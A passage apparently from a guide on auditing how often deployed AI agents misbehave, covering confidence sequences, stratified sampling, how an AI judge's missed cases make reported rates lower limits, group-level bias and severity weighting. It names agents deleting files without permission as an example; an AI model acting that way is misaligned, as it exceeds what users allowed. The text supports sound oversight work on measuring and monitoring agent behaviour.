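However, an auditor who fixed the sample size in advance would need only about 385 labels for an interval of that width, without using an AI judge. Being able to stop at any time more than doubled the number of labels needed here. That flexibility is worthwhile when the auditor wants to know whether a rate exceeds some limit, because a few dozen transcripts may be enough to show that a very bad agent exceeds it. An auditor who intends to reach a given margin of error anyway is better off fixing the sample size.

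Good strata can make up for the extra checks a confidence sequence needs. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 species labels from wildlife cameras in Kenya, stratified by label and camera location. To estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, their confidence sequence typically needed 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier sequence and 1,481 for an ordinary confidence interval from a simple random sample of fixed size. On two of their three other datasets, the ordinary interval needed fewer checks than their sequence.

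The guarantee for a stream of transcripts also requires the true rate to stay the same during the audit. If the developer updates the agent halfway through, the early transcripts come from a different version of the agent. An auditor can avoid this problem by sampling from a closed list, such as all of last month's transcripts, and using a method designed for fixed populations, such as that of Lin and colleagues.

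### Reading a developer's rate of unwanted behaviour

A developer can use these methods to estimate how often its agents do something unwanted, such as deleting files without permission, while working for real customers. To interpret the estimate, readers need to know how many transcripts people checked, how they chose them, how wide the confidence interval is and which behaviours count as unwanted.

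Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of a million sessions. People check half of the flagged sessions and confirm 80% of those, so the developer reports a problem rate of 0.08%. If nobody checked any unflagged sessions, that figure is only a lower limit. If people checked 3,000 unflagged sessions and found no problems, the judge could still have missed up to about 1,000, and the true rate could be 0.18%. The judge's recall would then be 44%.

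A breakdown by group can also mislead if the judge is less accurate for some groups. For example, an agent might misbehave in 1% of long sessions and 0.05% of short ones. If the judge catches 20% of the problems in long sessions and 85% in short ones, and never raises a false alarm, the published rates would be 0.2% and 0.04%. Long sessions would look about five times as risky as short ones, when they are actually twenty times as risky. The same could happen with languages if the judge works best in English. To find out how many problems the judge misses in each group, people have to check a random sample of that group's unflagged sessions.

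The categories matter because a single rate gives equal weight to a trivial lapse and a disaster. In the Kenyan data, wrong labels raised a measure of biodiversity from 4.9 to 8.2, because mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species. Confusing two common antelopes changes the measure little. Lin and colleagues therefore have the experts check the labels whose correction could change the final score most. A developer could likewise sample transcripts and report results by severity, with more human checks where a missed case would do the most harm.

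Some sessions may also be missing from the sampling frame, for example because contracts with business customers bar the developer from storing them. The published rate then covers only the stored sessions, and agents could misbehave more often for those customers.
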